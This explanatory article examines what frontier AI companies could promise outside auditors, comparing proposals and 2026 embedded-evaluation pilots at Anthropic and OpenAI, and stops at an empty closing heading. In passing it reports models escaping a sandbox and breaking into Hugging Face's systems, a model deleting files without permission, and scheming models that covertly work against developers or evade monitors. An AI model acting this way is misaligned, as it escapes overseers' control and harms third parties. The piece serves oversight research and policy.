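# An auditors' bill of rights: what frontier AI companies could promise the outsiders who audit them

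## What is an auditors' bill of rights, and why would AI auditors need one?

An auditors' bill of rights would be a public, voluntary charter in which a frontier AI company promises certain access, information and protections to the outside organisations that check its safety claims. Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. No company, standards body or legislature appears to have published a text under that name. The closest document is *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter in which the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, lists conditions for letting outsiders work inside a company.

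Constitutional bills of rights restrain the stronger party, the state. In an audit, the stronger party is the AI company, which can promise auditors access, information, and protection. Access means use of the models, and might include letting an auditor run its own tests on a version without safety filters. Information means the company's documents and what its staff know, such as internal risk assessments, incident reports, and the record of who approved a release and why. Protection covers what happens after the auditor finds something, especially whether it may publish and whether the company may punish it for doing so.

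These promises depend on one another. If an auditor has full access to a model but can't publish, only the company learns what the auditor found. Freedom to publish adds little if the auditor sees only the finished product, since a careful customer could find out almost as much. Documents alone are not enough either. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko quotes Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies. Chiodo thinks an auditor with a million documents gets as little done as one with none, and that auditors need people to talk to.

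### Who counts as an auditor

Such a charter would serve auditors, meaning outside organisations that use non-public information to check a company's safety claims or practices. Many writers call them "evaluators" or "assessors", and the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* uses "third-party AI assessment" to cover audits, evaluations and verification.

A fuller definition comes from *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which has nearly fifty authors and was led by Miles Brundage, who used to head policy work at OpenAI. It defines an audit as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, which a qualified party carries out so that others can rely on the result. An audit can include verification, which confirms a specific claim, such as how much computing power went into training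 a model, and evaluation, which measures something, such as how well the model writes malicious code.

Internal audit teams are one of several other groups that do related work. They keep some distance from the product teams, and companies sometimes describe them as independent. Brundage and colleagues reject that description because the company that wants to launch the product also pays the team's salaries.

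Government testing institutes are more independent because they are publicly funded, so AI companies don't control their income. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, and the smaller US Center for AI Standards and Innovation have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. But the companies took part in this testing voluntarily, so they still had a say in what the institutes saw.

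Red-teamers attack a model at the company's request, looking for ways to make it do harm. Around 2024, this generally meant that several specialists, such as biologists, each spent about ten hours trying whatever occurred to them. An evaluation organisation would instead run partly automated tests that it had spent thousands of hours building.

Finally, unaffiliated researchers, such as academics, journalists and civil-society groups, study AI products without a contract. They can publish what they find because they have signed no confidentiality agreement. In Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal*, Deb Raji, who studies algorithmic accountability, complains that such auditors have no legal protection despite their real impact. They need it because some tests of a company's defences against misuse require researchers to break its terms of use. A charter that covered only auditors under contract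 would not protect them unless the company added a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban anyone who tests in good faith.

### Testing a model and auditing a company

Up to the end of 2025, most outside work that used non-public access was model testing. A typical result might be that testers queried a model for three weeks and found no evidence that it can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. That is useful, but it applies to one version of one model, and a company can change the model within days.

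Auditors of a company also check whether the managers followed their own rules when they approved the release, and whether an employee could copy the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and take them out of the company. They look at what the company does with models it uses only internally, too. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of judging the whole from an isolated part, and they point out that a model can cause harm even if the company never releases it.

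The paper's scale of AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which has four levels based on how much confidence an audit can support, makes roughly the same distinction. An AAL-1 audit takes a few weeks to a few months and costs $300,000 to $600,000, by the paper's own very uncertain estimate. The auditors mostly take the company's statements at face value. An AAL-2 audit takes months and costs perhaps $1 million or more. The auditors also interview staff, see records of decisions and information on past incidents, and base their conclusions mainly on evidence they have gathered themselves. The two upper levels, which are meant to catch deliberate deception as well as error, were not yet achievable when the paper appeared in January 2026.

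The more an audit examines the company rather than the model, the more it depends on the company's promises to share information. A tester who can query a model may discover things about it that the company did not know, but an auditor can read meeting notes only if someone hands them over.

### Why auditors bargain from weakness

The company's first advantage over an auditor is that it owns the model. If the model's weights are secret, no one else can provide it, so an auditor that wants more access than ordinary customers have must ask the company. Brundage and colleagues surveyed current practice and found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access that any user had.

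The company also picks the auditor. If it disliked one auditor's terms, it could try another or do without. Auditors are scarce, but that would give them leverage only if the company had to hire one. The same survey put the number of people working full time on outside safety assessment of frontier AI at a few hundred, including government staff.

Brundage and colleagues found that companies typically grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. This secrecy weakens an auditor's position in negotiation, because the auditor cannot point to what another company conceded. It also makes audit reports harder to interpret. If a report doesn't mention the company's internal use of its models, for example, a reader cannot tell whether the auditors found nothing wrong there or had agreed not to look. OpenAI, however, has published excerpts from the agreements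 it uses for testing before release.

The company knows the launch date and sets the audit timetable around it. Auditors rarely get more than a few weeks and often get only days, whereas certification in aviation takes months. During that time the company may update the model, which can invalidate earlier results, or cap queries so low that testing becomes very slow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shortages of access, information and time, and warns that they can make evaluations less rigorous.

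The contract may let the company cut passages from the auditors' report or block its publication. Some cuts protect real secrets, such as details that would help someone steal the model, but outsiders can't tell those cuts from ones that spare the company embarrassment.

The company can also end the auditor's access. An auditor that wants to test the next model therefore has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if its fee does not depend on what it finds. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) illustrates this with an invented evaluator who writes a favourable report because he fears that he won't be invited back if it is anything short of glowing. Brundage and colleagues describe this pressure more cautiously, as something auditors "may face". The argument is based on incentives, and direct evidence will always be hard to find because only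 the auditor knows what it decided to leave out.

Much of this picture comes from the auditors, who are the weaker party. Brundage and his co-authors relied on their own experience where they could find no published source, and several of them work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, three organisations that evaluate frontier models. This is a reason for some care with the details. But the contracts are confidential, so there is little other evidence, and people who have worked under such terms are better placed than most to describe them.

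A company has a reason to give up some of this power: an audit helps it with customers, insurers or a court only if they believe the auditor was free to find fault. A company that can choose its auditor, rush the work, edit the report and dismiss the auditor will struggle to persuade a sceptic, even when its models are safe and the report is honest.

### The early tests, 2023 to 2025

The first well-known cases date from the first half of 2023, when the evaluation team of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 before release. The team later became METR. OpenAI gave it several early versions of GPT-4, but not the more capable final version or the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further for particular tasks). According to Semafor's *New group aims to professionalize AI auditing*, the testers of Claude 2 wanted to stay impartial and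 told Anthropic little about their methods, and the process went less smoothly than the company had hoped. Anthropic said the collaboration had required a good deal of scientific and engineering support from its staff.

Outsiders began to call these exercises audits. In May 2024 Beth Barnes clarified on METR's behalf that it had not audited GPT-4 or Claude and had not meant to claim so. She described the tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. METR had worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally committed to considering the results when deciding on release. METR had also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation. Her list of what was missing would work quite well as a first draft of an auditors' bill of rights.

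Critics complained in the same year that the companies hardly used outside evaluators. On the public record, METR had had no special access since the 2023 tests. In the one recent case of sharing before release, Google DeepMind had let outside groups, apparently including the UK institute, test its Gemini models, but only with the safety training in place and without fine-tuning. METR conceded that it lacked the capacity to promise every company a thorough evaluation at short notice, but it saw the companies' willingness to share as the bigger bottleneck. Axios' *Everybody wants to audit AI, but nobody knows how* (2024) reported that Senator John Hickenlooper wanted a path to certification for third-party auditors, while some companies preferred to rely on their own risk research.

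By the end of 2025, the British and American institutes had tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI before release. METR had also reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage, which Brundage and colleagues count among the first audits at AAL-1. That December, eight organisations, including METR and Transluce, founded the AI Evaluator Forum to agree on shared standards. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that in September 2026 frontier AI companies committed to giving outside evaluators access like that of employees. This commitment made the terms of access much more pressing.

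### Charter, contract and statute

Suppose an auditor wants to read a company's internal incident reports, including one about a model that deleted files it had no permission to touch.

In a charter, the company would publicly promise that every auditor it engages may see its incident reports. Auditors would then know what to ask for before negotiating, and could hold other companies to the same standard. If the company later refused to share the reports, the auditor could say so, and readers could compare the refusal with the promise. The auditor might be able to do little else, and the company could rewrite the charter whenever it liked.

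A contract gives one auditor a right it can enforce in court while the agreement lasts. But the company may negotiate that right down to cover only incidents involving the model under test, and the next auditor may not get the right at all. If the terms are confidential, nobody outside the agreements will know that the auditors' rights differ.

A statute could require even an unwilling company to hand the reports over, and let an authority penalise a refusal, if legislators chose to regulate disclosure. Johnson (2026), in *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, reports that California's governor signed two laws on evaluators in September 2026. One sets standards for "independent verification organizations" that would employ evaluators, and the other creates a registry of evaluators. Rules about who may act as an auditor do not by themselves require a company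 to share its files.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company that signs and follows it is presumed to comply with the EU's AI Act. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) notes that the Code asks developers of models that could pose "systemic risks" to give external evaluators free access for testing. The Code calls for "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues observe, does not specify what that means in practice. An auditor who asked a signatory for last year's incident reports could not rely on the Code to settle whether the company had to provide them.

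## What do the existing proposals ask companies to promise?

Most of the proposals date from the second half of September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just committed his company to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with nearly the same access as its staff. On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Both promises were voluntary, and phrases like "employee-level access" left many details undefined. Within three weeks, evaluators, researchers and OpenAI had each published their own terms.

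The AI Evaluator Forum released its open letter on 18 September with more than 100 signatures. Transluce, which chairs the Forum, now lists more than 200 on its *Governance* page. The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, the 2024 Nobel laureate in physics, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency. Everyone signed as an individual, so the letter doesn't commit any organisation to anything. Several signatories also run evaluation organisations that would gain work if companies did as the letter asks. The terms therefore represent one side's position, though that is not an argument against them.

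Three days later GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, published a longer paper on the same subject, *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026). Its lead author, Jacob Charnock, also led the paper on external access to models that found the EU's Code of Practice vague. Two of the eight authors, Markus Anderljung and Stephen Casper, also signed the Forum's letter, so agreement between the two texts is weak evidence of a wider consensus.

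Apollo Research followed on 30 September with principles for one family of risks, loss of control through scheming. A scheming model covertly works against its developers to pursue goals they did not intend. Apollo welcomed the companies' commitments but warned that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on development decisions.

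### What evaluators and researchers want

The Forum's letter sets five conditions. Under the independence condition, companies would rely on evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs, that have no other significant business with such companies, and that take no payment that depends on their findings. The evaluators should also keep full editorial control and disclose their conflicts of interest. Under the expertise condition, companies would embed several organisations with different specialisms and let them report disagreements with one another or with the company's staff.

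Under the transparency condition, evaluators would publish their methods and findings, what access they had and the terms they worked under. Companies would have to narrow their non-disclosure agreements and give evaluators prompt, unfiltered access to the board. A company could redact a report only through a time-limited process, and only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety.

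The letter also asks companies not to retaliate against evaluators for their findings, for choosing reasonable methods, or for reaching an unflattering conclusion. The Forum wants protection from retaliatory lawsuits, and funding arrangements that assure evaluators they will be paid even after a bad report. The remaining condition is access equivalent to that of the company's own highly privileged employees. It covers systems, data, tools, physical spaces, and candid one-to-one conversations with relevant staff.

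A company could turn this list into a charter fairly quickly, but it would have to supply the numbers itself, because the Forum does not specify how long a redaction review may take, how often evaluators should report or how long they should stay.

Charnock and colleagues get closer to a working agreement. They break an embedded assessment into seven questions: what evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms govern the work, how they disclose findings, and how they escalate concerns. They give a range of possible answers to each. On disclosure, for example, the public might learn nothing, learn only that a review took place, or get a summary or a detailed report. On timing, the company might invite evaluators at a time that suits it, or evaluators might arrive unannounced.

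Their own recommendations are mostly demanding. At a minimum, evaluators should examine three aspects of a company's internal use of AI: whether its monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its AI agents (models that carry out tasks with some autonomy), whether those agents can get round their restrictions, and whether its models are aligned, meaning roughly that they behave as the developer intends. Evaluators should work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every quarter. The company may redact sensitive information but not unfavourable findings, and the evaluators should state whether any redaction matters to their conclusions.

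Charnock and colleagues also set out what the company should do after the report. It should make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings, then publish which recommendations it will adopt, with a plan, and report its progress. Serious or unresolved concerns should go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. As the practice matures, Charnock and colleagues want a route to government for cases in which every internal route has failed.

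The paper also addresses companies' worries about on-site evaluators, who use up staff time and may come across trade secrets by accident or uncover something that creates legal trouble. Its remedies include supervising evaluators' activity, limiting what they can take off site, and imposing cooling-off periods by contract. Standard contract templates would save both sides from drafting each agreement from scratch.

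Auditors had little experience with embedded work when the paper appeared. One METR employee had spent three weeks testing some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its agents. Later, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating an incident, but could not query the model involved. No one had yet tried continuous assessment with quarterly reports at a frontier AI company. The case for it therefore rests on argument and on the example of industries such as nuclear power and banking, where inspectors already work on site.

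Apollo Research starts from what a company claims about its models. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), it lists four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

- Training did not encourage the model to subvert its developers.
- Strong tests suggest that the model has no tendency to do so.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using it internally.
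- If the model had reasoned about subversion, someone or something would have detected it.

An evaluator then tries to confirm or refute each claim and publishes the result. The claims determine what access the evaluator needs. To check that a model never attempted subversion in internal use, an evaluator needs records of that use, because the finished model would be of little help. One clear counter-example in those records would refute the claim. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the same point about a real case, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Apollo argues that tests of the final checkpoint (the last saved version of a model) could not have caught the problem because it arose much earlier in development.

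### A standard that auditors apply to themselves

The Forum's letter cites an older text, AEF-1, as one example of how to turn such conditions into a standard. The Forum published AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on 4 December 2025. It is about 19 pages long, including a checklist.

Its independence clauses require that the company under evaluation exercised no organisational or financial control over the evaluator, and that the evaluator clearly disclosed any relevant conflicts of interest. One checklist item is whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Evaluators must also disclose equity stakes, including any that a competitor holds in them.

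The letter names three early adopters: Transluce, for an evaluation concerning mental health; METR, for its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026; and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, in its principles for AI work. All three are evaluators. An evaluator can adopt much of AEF-1 by filling in the checklist and publishing the answers, without a promise from any company. This helps readers of its reports, but a company that wanted to write a charter would have to make its own commitments.

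Bak-Coleman thinks the AEF-1 standard is full of loopholes. He compares it with the rules of scientific journals, which usually count recent interests as well as current ones; *PNAS* looks back 48 months. AEF-1's question about employment covers only people who work for the auditor and the company at the same time, so it misses someone who has just left the company or is about to join it. In METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic, the answer on the checklist was "No" even though one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job.

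He is right about the wording of the question. But he cites METR's own published disclosures for the job talks, so readers did learn of this conflict another way. The general duty to disclose conflicts seems to have worked better than the specific question, at least with an evaluator willing to be open.

His point about competitors is harder to answer. AEF-1 bars the company under evaluation from controlling the evaluator, but it does not expressly bar a rival from doing so. Anthropic invested in Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, in April 2025, and OpenAI named Goodfire as one of its assessors in November 2026. If Anthropic still holds the stake, AEF-1 would only require Goodfire to disclose it. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements don't reveal whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. The Forum's later letter is stricter because it excludes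 evaluators that any frontier AI company owns or governs. Still, both texts might allow an investment without control.

Bak-Coleman (2026) argued in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* that many of the Forum's twelve members have close ties to the AI industry through their funders and former employers. If so, the people who wrote the rules on conflicts of interest have such conflicts themselves. Some evaluators do set themselves stricter rules than those in the checklist. Apollo Research, for example, removes anyone with a financial interest in an organisation from evaluations of it.

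### What the companies have written

The industry's most detailed text, *Third-Party Assessments* (4 August 2025), predates the push for embedded evaluation. Its publisher is the Frontier Model Forum, whose members develop frontier models. The report sorts outside assessments by what they do for the developer. Some confirm the company's own work, for instance by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. Others examine the company's safety claims with different methods, which the report calls robustness. A third kind supplements the company's staff when they lack expertise or time.

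An assessor that supplements a developer's staff is closer to a contractor than to an auditor, and the Frontier Model Forum's report expressly excludes broader auditing practices. The report describes what member firms do or are considering "rather than prescribed standards", which it says did not yet exist. According to the report, developers bring in assessors where appropriate, at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results.

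Even so, the report supports some of what evaluators ask for. It accepts that repeating a company's tests may require a near-identical version of the model and full records of the original procedure. It also accepts that reviewing the company's overall safety argument requires comprehensive documents, including the thresholds and criteria behind its decisions. An auditor could quote those passages in a negotiation.

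OpenAI published its own principles for third-party assessments on 22 September 2026, four days after the Forum's letter. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes four areas for testing and seven principles that OpenAI wants outside assessors to follow. One principle gives the company time to fix what assessors find before they publish. OpenAI added protocols when it announced its first four embedded assessors in November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has headings on scope, secure on-site work, dispute resolution, discussions with employees, conflicts of interest, and publication, so the company is answering many of the questions Charnock and colleagues raised.

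The table compares the main terms. The Frontier Model Forum has no column because its report describes practices but contains no promises. A dash means the table lists no specific term, not that the organisation opposes the right.

| Possible right | AI Evaluator Forum (letter) | Charnock and colleagues | Apollo Research | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access parity | With senior staff who assess comparable risks | With staff who assess similar risks, or senior alignment researchers | "Employee-equivalent" access, deep and persistent | Altman promised employee-level access; the pilot has a defined scope |
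| Staff interviews | Candid one-to-one conversations | Access to relevant staff, for example in interviews and meetings | – | Protocol on discussions with employees |
| Publication | Findings, evidence, methods and terms of access | Detailed report at least quarterly | Public reports on whether the company's claims hold | Publication after time to fix problems |
| Redaction limits | Five permitted grounds and a time limit on the process | Narrow right; evaluators state whether cuts affect conclusions | Evaluators may explain the limits on their work | – |
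| Protection from retaliation | Yes, including from lawsuits | Legal protections, agreed in advance | – | – |
| Funding | No pay that depends on findings; funding that survives a bad report | Terms on independence, agreed in advance | Enough resources to do the work | Disclosure of conflicts and cooling-off periods |
| Escalation to the board | Prompt and unfiltered contact | For serious or unresolved concerns | Findings should carry weight in development decisions | Protocol on oversight and disputes |

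### Where the proposals disagree

Giving auditors the same access as employees is a popular idea partly because it doesn't specify which employees. A recruiter and a researcher who trains models see very different things. The Forum compares auditors to senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments. Charnock and colleagues accept that comparison but add senior alignment researchers as an alternative. The choice would matter at a company whose risk team works mainly from other teams' summaries. An auditor with the same access as that team would share its blind spots, whereas an alignment researcher may work directly with models during training.

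OpenAI's pilot has already produced a dispute of this kind. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as apparently much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but judged that the pilot did not meet Altman's pledge. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House Accord, a separate set of voluntary commitments, and Mowshowitz found that claim plausible. Such disputes would be easier to settle if a charter specified which kind of employee's access auditors would receive.

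Parity also depends on the auditor's task. The Forum asks for equivalent access only for the purposes of the evaluation, so whoever sets the evaluation's scope also decides much of what the auditor sees. Charnock and colleagues want broad, continuous assessments, partly so that evaluators can follow up surprises and check that a fix still works months later. Where that isn't feasible yet, they would accept periodic reviews of flexible length as a stopgap. Apollo's method is tied more closely to specific claims, which makes its conclusions easier to interpret but could leave risks outside those claims unexamined.

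Apollo Research also wants persistent access but has so far accepted less. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes six people working inside OpenAI for four months under "scoped rules of access". That is already a large commitment for such a small field, and a continuous presence at every frontier AI company would need many more people. A company could promise continuous access in good faith and find that no auditor had the staff to use it.

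Charnock and colleagues propose at least one detailed public report per quarter, while the Forum sets no interval. OpenAI wants time to fix problems, which could conflict with a fixed schedule. Suppose an auditor finds a security hole a week before its report is due. Publishing the details at once may help attackers. But if the auditor has to wait until the company has fixed the hole, the company can delay the report by working slowly. The auditor could publish the rest of the report on time and hold back only the dangerous details, but the company would have to agree in advance on how long it could keep those details out.

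The proposals differ most over whether a company may refuse access. The Forum allows exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties. Charnock and colleagues would let a company refuse a request for additional information if it gave the evaluator a specific reason. In the pilot with OpenAI, Apollo accepted limits on its access but secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it essential to the agreement.

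If a company refused to show an auditor its incident reports, it would normally break its promise under the Forum's terms. Under Charnock and colleagues' terms, the auditor would at least learn the reason and could describe the gap in its public report as a limitation. Apollo's right would let the auditor tell readers that it never saw the reports and what it therefore could not conclude, but the company would have broken no promise. Such a statement puts pressure on the company only if customers, regulators or the board care about it. Apollo's right is probably the easiest of these terms to win. OpenAI agreed to it while keeping access limited, although that is only one agreement.

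## What have AI companies granted auditors so far?

Until September 2026, companies' written policies on outside evaluation committed them to very little. Anthropic's policy provided for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and Google DeepMind's used the same phrase. OpenAI's policy was to work with third parties "when available and feasible". Charnock and colleagues, who collected these passages, found that most outside evaluators still worked through an API, the interface customers' software uses to send requests to a model.

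In June, METR tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release (METR, 2026). It ran the model on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but these could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. METR concluded that the model was probably in line with the existing trend, partly because a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic supported that conclusion.

### The September pledges

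Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argued that AI companies must slow down so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He wanted every frontier AI company to give "ongoing, employee-like access" to a team of embedded evaluators. The team would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and the training process. Amodei considered embedding evaluators the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and wrote that Anthropic was "unilaterally committing to this step now".

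Altman replied on 12 September in a post that called independent evaluators with employee-like access "a great idea" and added "we will do the same" (reproduced in Wheatley, 2026, *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He gave no date and named no evaluator. He also didn't use the word "ongoing", although a promise to do the same as Anthropic arguably includes it.

Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also said he agreed with Amodei. Charnock and colleagues say that Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, have signalled general support for embedded assessments, which is less than a promise to host one. They name these two only as examples, and neither is from Google DeepMind.

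### Short visits before the pledges

Anthropic and OpenAI had both given auditors access before, for specific, limited jobs. In a three-week pilot at Anthropic in March 2026, one METR employee tried to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's AI agents, and examined which activity the monitors covered and how reliably they flagged harm. METR did not report testing how Anthropic's staff responded to alarms. The pilot was small, but it found several weaknesses that Anthropic had not known about.

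OpenAI's first embedded assessment followed an accident during internal testing. Its models escaped from their sandbox (a closed environment meant to contain them) and broke into Hugging Face's live systems. OpenAI then let METR and Redwood Research investigate on site in July and August. The visit grew from two planned days to six. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of agent behaviour and 1.2 million message-board entries to review. They gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable and cost roughly $400,000 in API credits.

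The investigators could read what the model involved had done, but they could not query it, so they could not run experiments to find out why. They also had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. Charnock and colleagues argue that companies should agree on access before an incident, so that investigators already know the systems and don't have to negotiate during an emergency.

### METR's team at Anthropic

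On 15 October, about five weeks after Amodei's essay, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive employee-like access. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) gives the main terms of METR's access to Anthropic. Six METR staff have company hardware and desks at Anthropic. They have roughly the same access to internal tools and systems as the company's own risk assessment team, and Anthropic encourages employees to share information with them as they would with that team. Anthropic pays METR nothing and cannot veto its reports, though it can require some redactions.

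These terms match the pledge fairly well. They specify which employees METR's staff should match in access, and they allow informal conversation. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be generous. It was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and it devoted much of that week's investor presentation to its safety measures.

METR published two documents about Anthropic on 5 November. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) checks part of a report that Anthropic had published in August. For the review, Anthropic gave METR the private version of that report and much other non-public data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe,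 but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. With only API access, METR would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic's judgement about the threshold. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative about the acceleration, so the public saw less of the evidence than METR did.

Both documents concern a single risk, that AI will speed up AI research. Amodei had also promised that embedded evaluators would report incidents and help assess training pipelines. METR had been inside for only three weeks, so it is too early to count this as a failure or to know whether the access is "ongoing".

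In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejected the idea a month before the arrangement began. He argued that METR had too few staff and was too close to Anthropic, which could revoke whatever authority METR had. Six people is an improvement on one, but still a very small team for a company of Anthropic's size. The revocation objection is harder to answer because the arrangement is voluntary. Amodei's banking comparison is weak here, since a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

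Amodei now wants a legal requirement for embedded evaluators with employee-like access. His November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposed principles for AI legislation, and *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists embedded evaluators as the third.

Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access than it gives METR and more limited rights to publish. They include SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and the company was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face. Anthropic pledged to embed "a team", so a single team is enough to keep the pledge. But an auditor that wants METR's terms has no general promise to cite, as it would if Anthropic had a charter.

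### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI took about nine weeks to turn Altman's post into agreements. On 16 November it announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would assess its models and safeguards, each with its own assignment. Depending on the evaluation, they would receive "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". Mowshowitz quotes the company's list, which includes checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with staff.

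**Apollo Research** has the largest team whose size is public, with six people for four months. They will assess, in two stages, the four claims about subversion that Apollo set out in September. For the first stage, OpenAI promised access to selected released and unreleased models and checkpoints, relevant training data, records of its interventions in training, and behaviour its monitors flagged. Apollo will publish one report on training incentives and another on evaluations, internal use and detectability.

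Apollo can speak freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts Apollo, it must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. OpenAI told NPR that assessors may ask to talk to other employees. But an employee worried about a model would have to tell the company about the conversation before having it, which might well deter some people.

By early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, had complained that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Apollo had already said that the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. This is one side's account of an unfinished pilot. But if Meinke is right, Apollo will struggle to test the claim that models never attempted subversion in internal use, because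 most of the evidence for that lies outside training.

**Transluce** has six weeks, starting in early December, to review the alignment tests that OpenAI runs in post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape a model's behaviour. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce's staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and read their raw chains of thought, the reasoning that models write out before they answer. They can also read selected internal evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and testing, and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. They can use some of their own tools and tests.

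OpenAI vets and approves the people Transluce sends. It also decides whether to grant requests for further access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI provides computing power, devices and workspace, but pays no fee. Both sides intend to follow the pilot in early 2027 with a fuller assessment that involves broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details.

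**METR** is to look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many tasks and developers reward the attempts that succeed. METR can sample records of the model's attempts, checkpoints, and logs from monitors that checked for misbehaviour. It sets its own priorities, but in the first phase it must stay within this one run. OpenAI had recently worked with METR to stress-test its monitors, and has preliminarily agreed to a further assessment of them. The company wrote that it "intends" to conduct both assessments, so these terms are less firm than Apollo's or Transluce's.

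**Goodfire** will use its own software to study what happens inside models during training. OpenAI expects its own researchers to be the main audience and to use the findings to make models safer. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. Goodfire also plans to publish some findings, but giving outsiders results they can rely on, as an audit should, is a secondary aim in OpenAI's description.

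The table sets these arrangements beside the earlier ones. A dash means that it gives no figure.

| Arrangement | People | Length | What auditors may examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, March 2026 | 1 | 3 weeks | Monitoring of internal agents | Only some of the systems |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August 2026 | – | 6 days on site | Transcripts and messages from the Hugging Face incident | No queries to the model involved |
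| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | 6 | Pledged as ongoing | Roughly what the risk assessment team can see | Some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | 6 | 4 months | Selected models, checkpoints and training records | OpenAI approves which staff may talk freely |
| Transluce at OpenAI | – | 6 weeks | A handful of models and selected alignment tests | OpenAI decides on further access |
| METR at OpenAI, alignment assessment | – | – | One large training run | Nothing outside that run in the first phase |
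| Goodfire at OpenAI | – | – | The inner workings of models in training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's six-person team alone could put in about 100 person-weeks if everyone works full time, compared with three for METR's March pilot. OpenAI has therefore let in much more outside labour than it or Anthropic had before the pledges. The complaints are mostly about what these outsiders are allowed to see.

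Anthropic and OpenAI also define access differently. Anthropic uses a team of employees as the benchmark, and METR should usually be able to open any file that team can. OpenAI specifies the materials for each assessment, and an assessor has to ask for anything else. The difference matters most when an auditor finds something unexpected, because nobody could have listed the relevant records in advance.

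### Has OpenAI kept Altman's promise?

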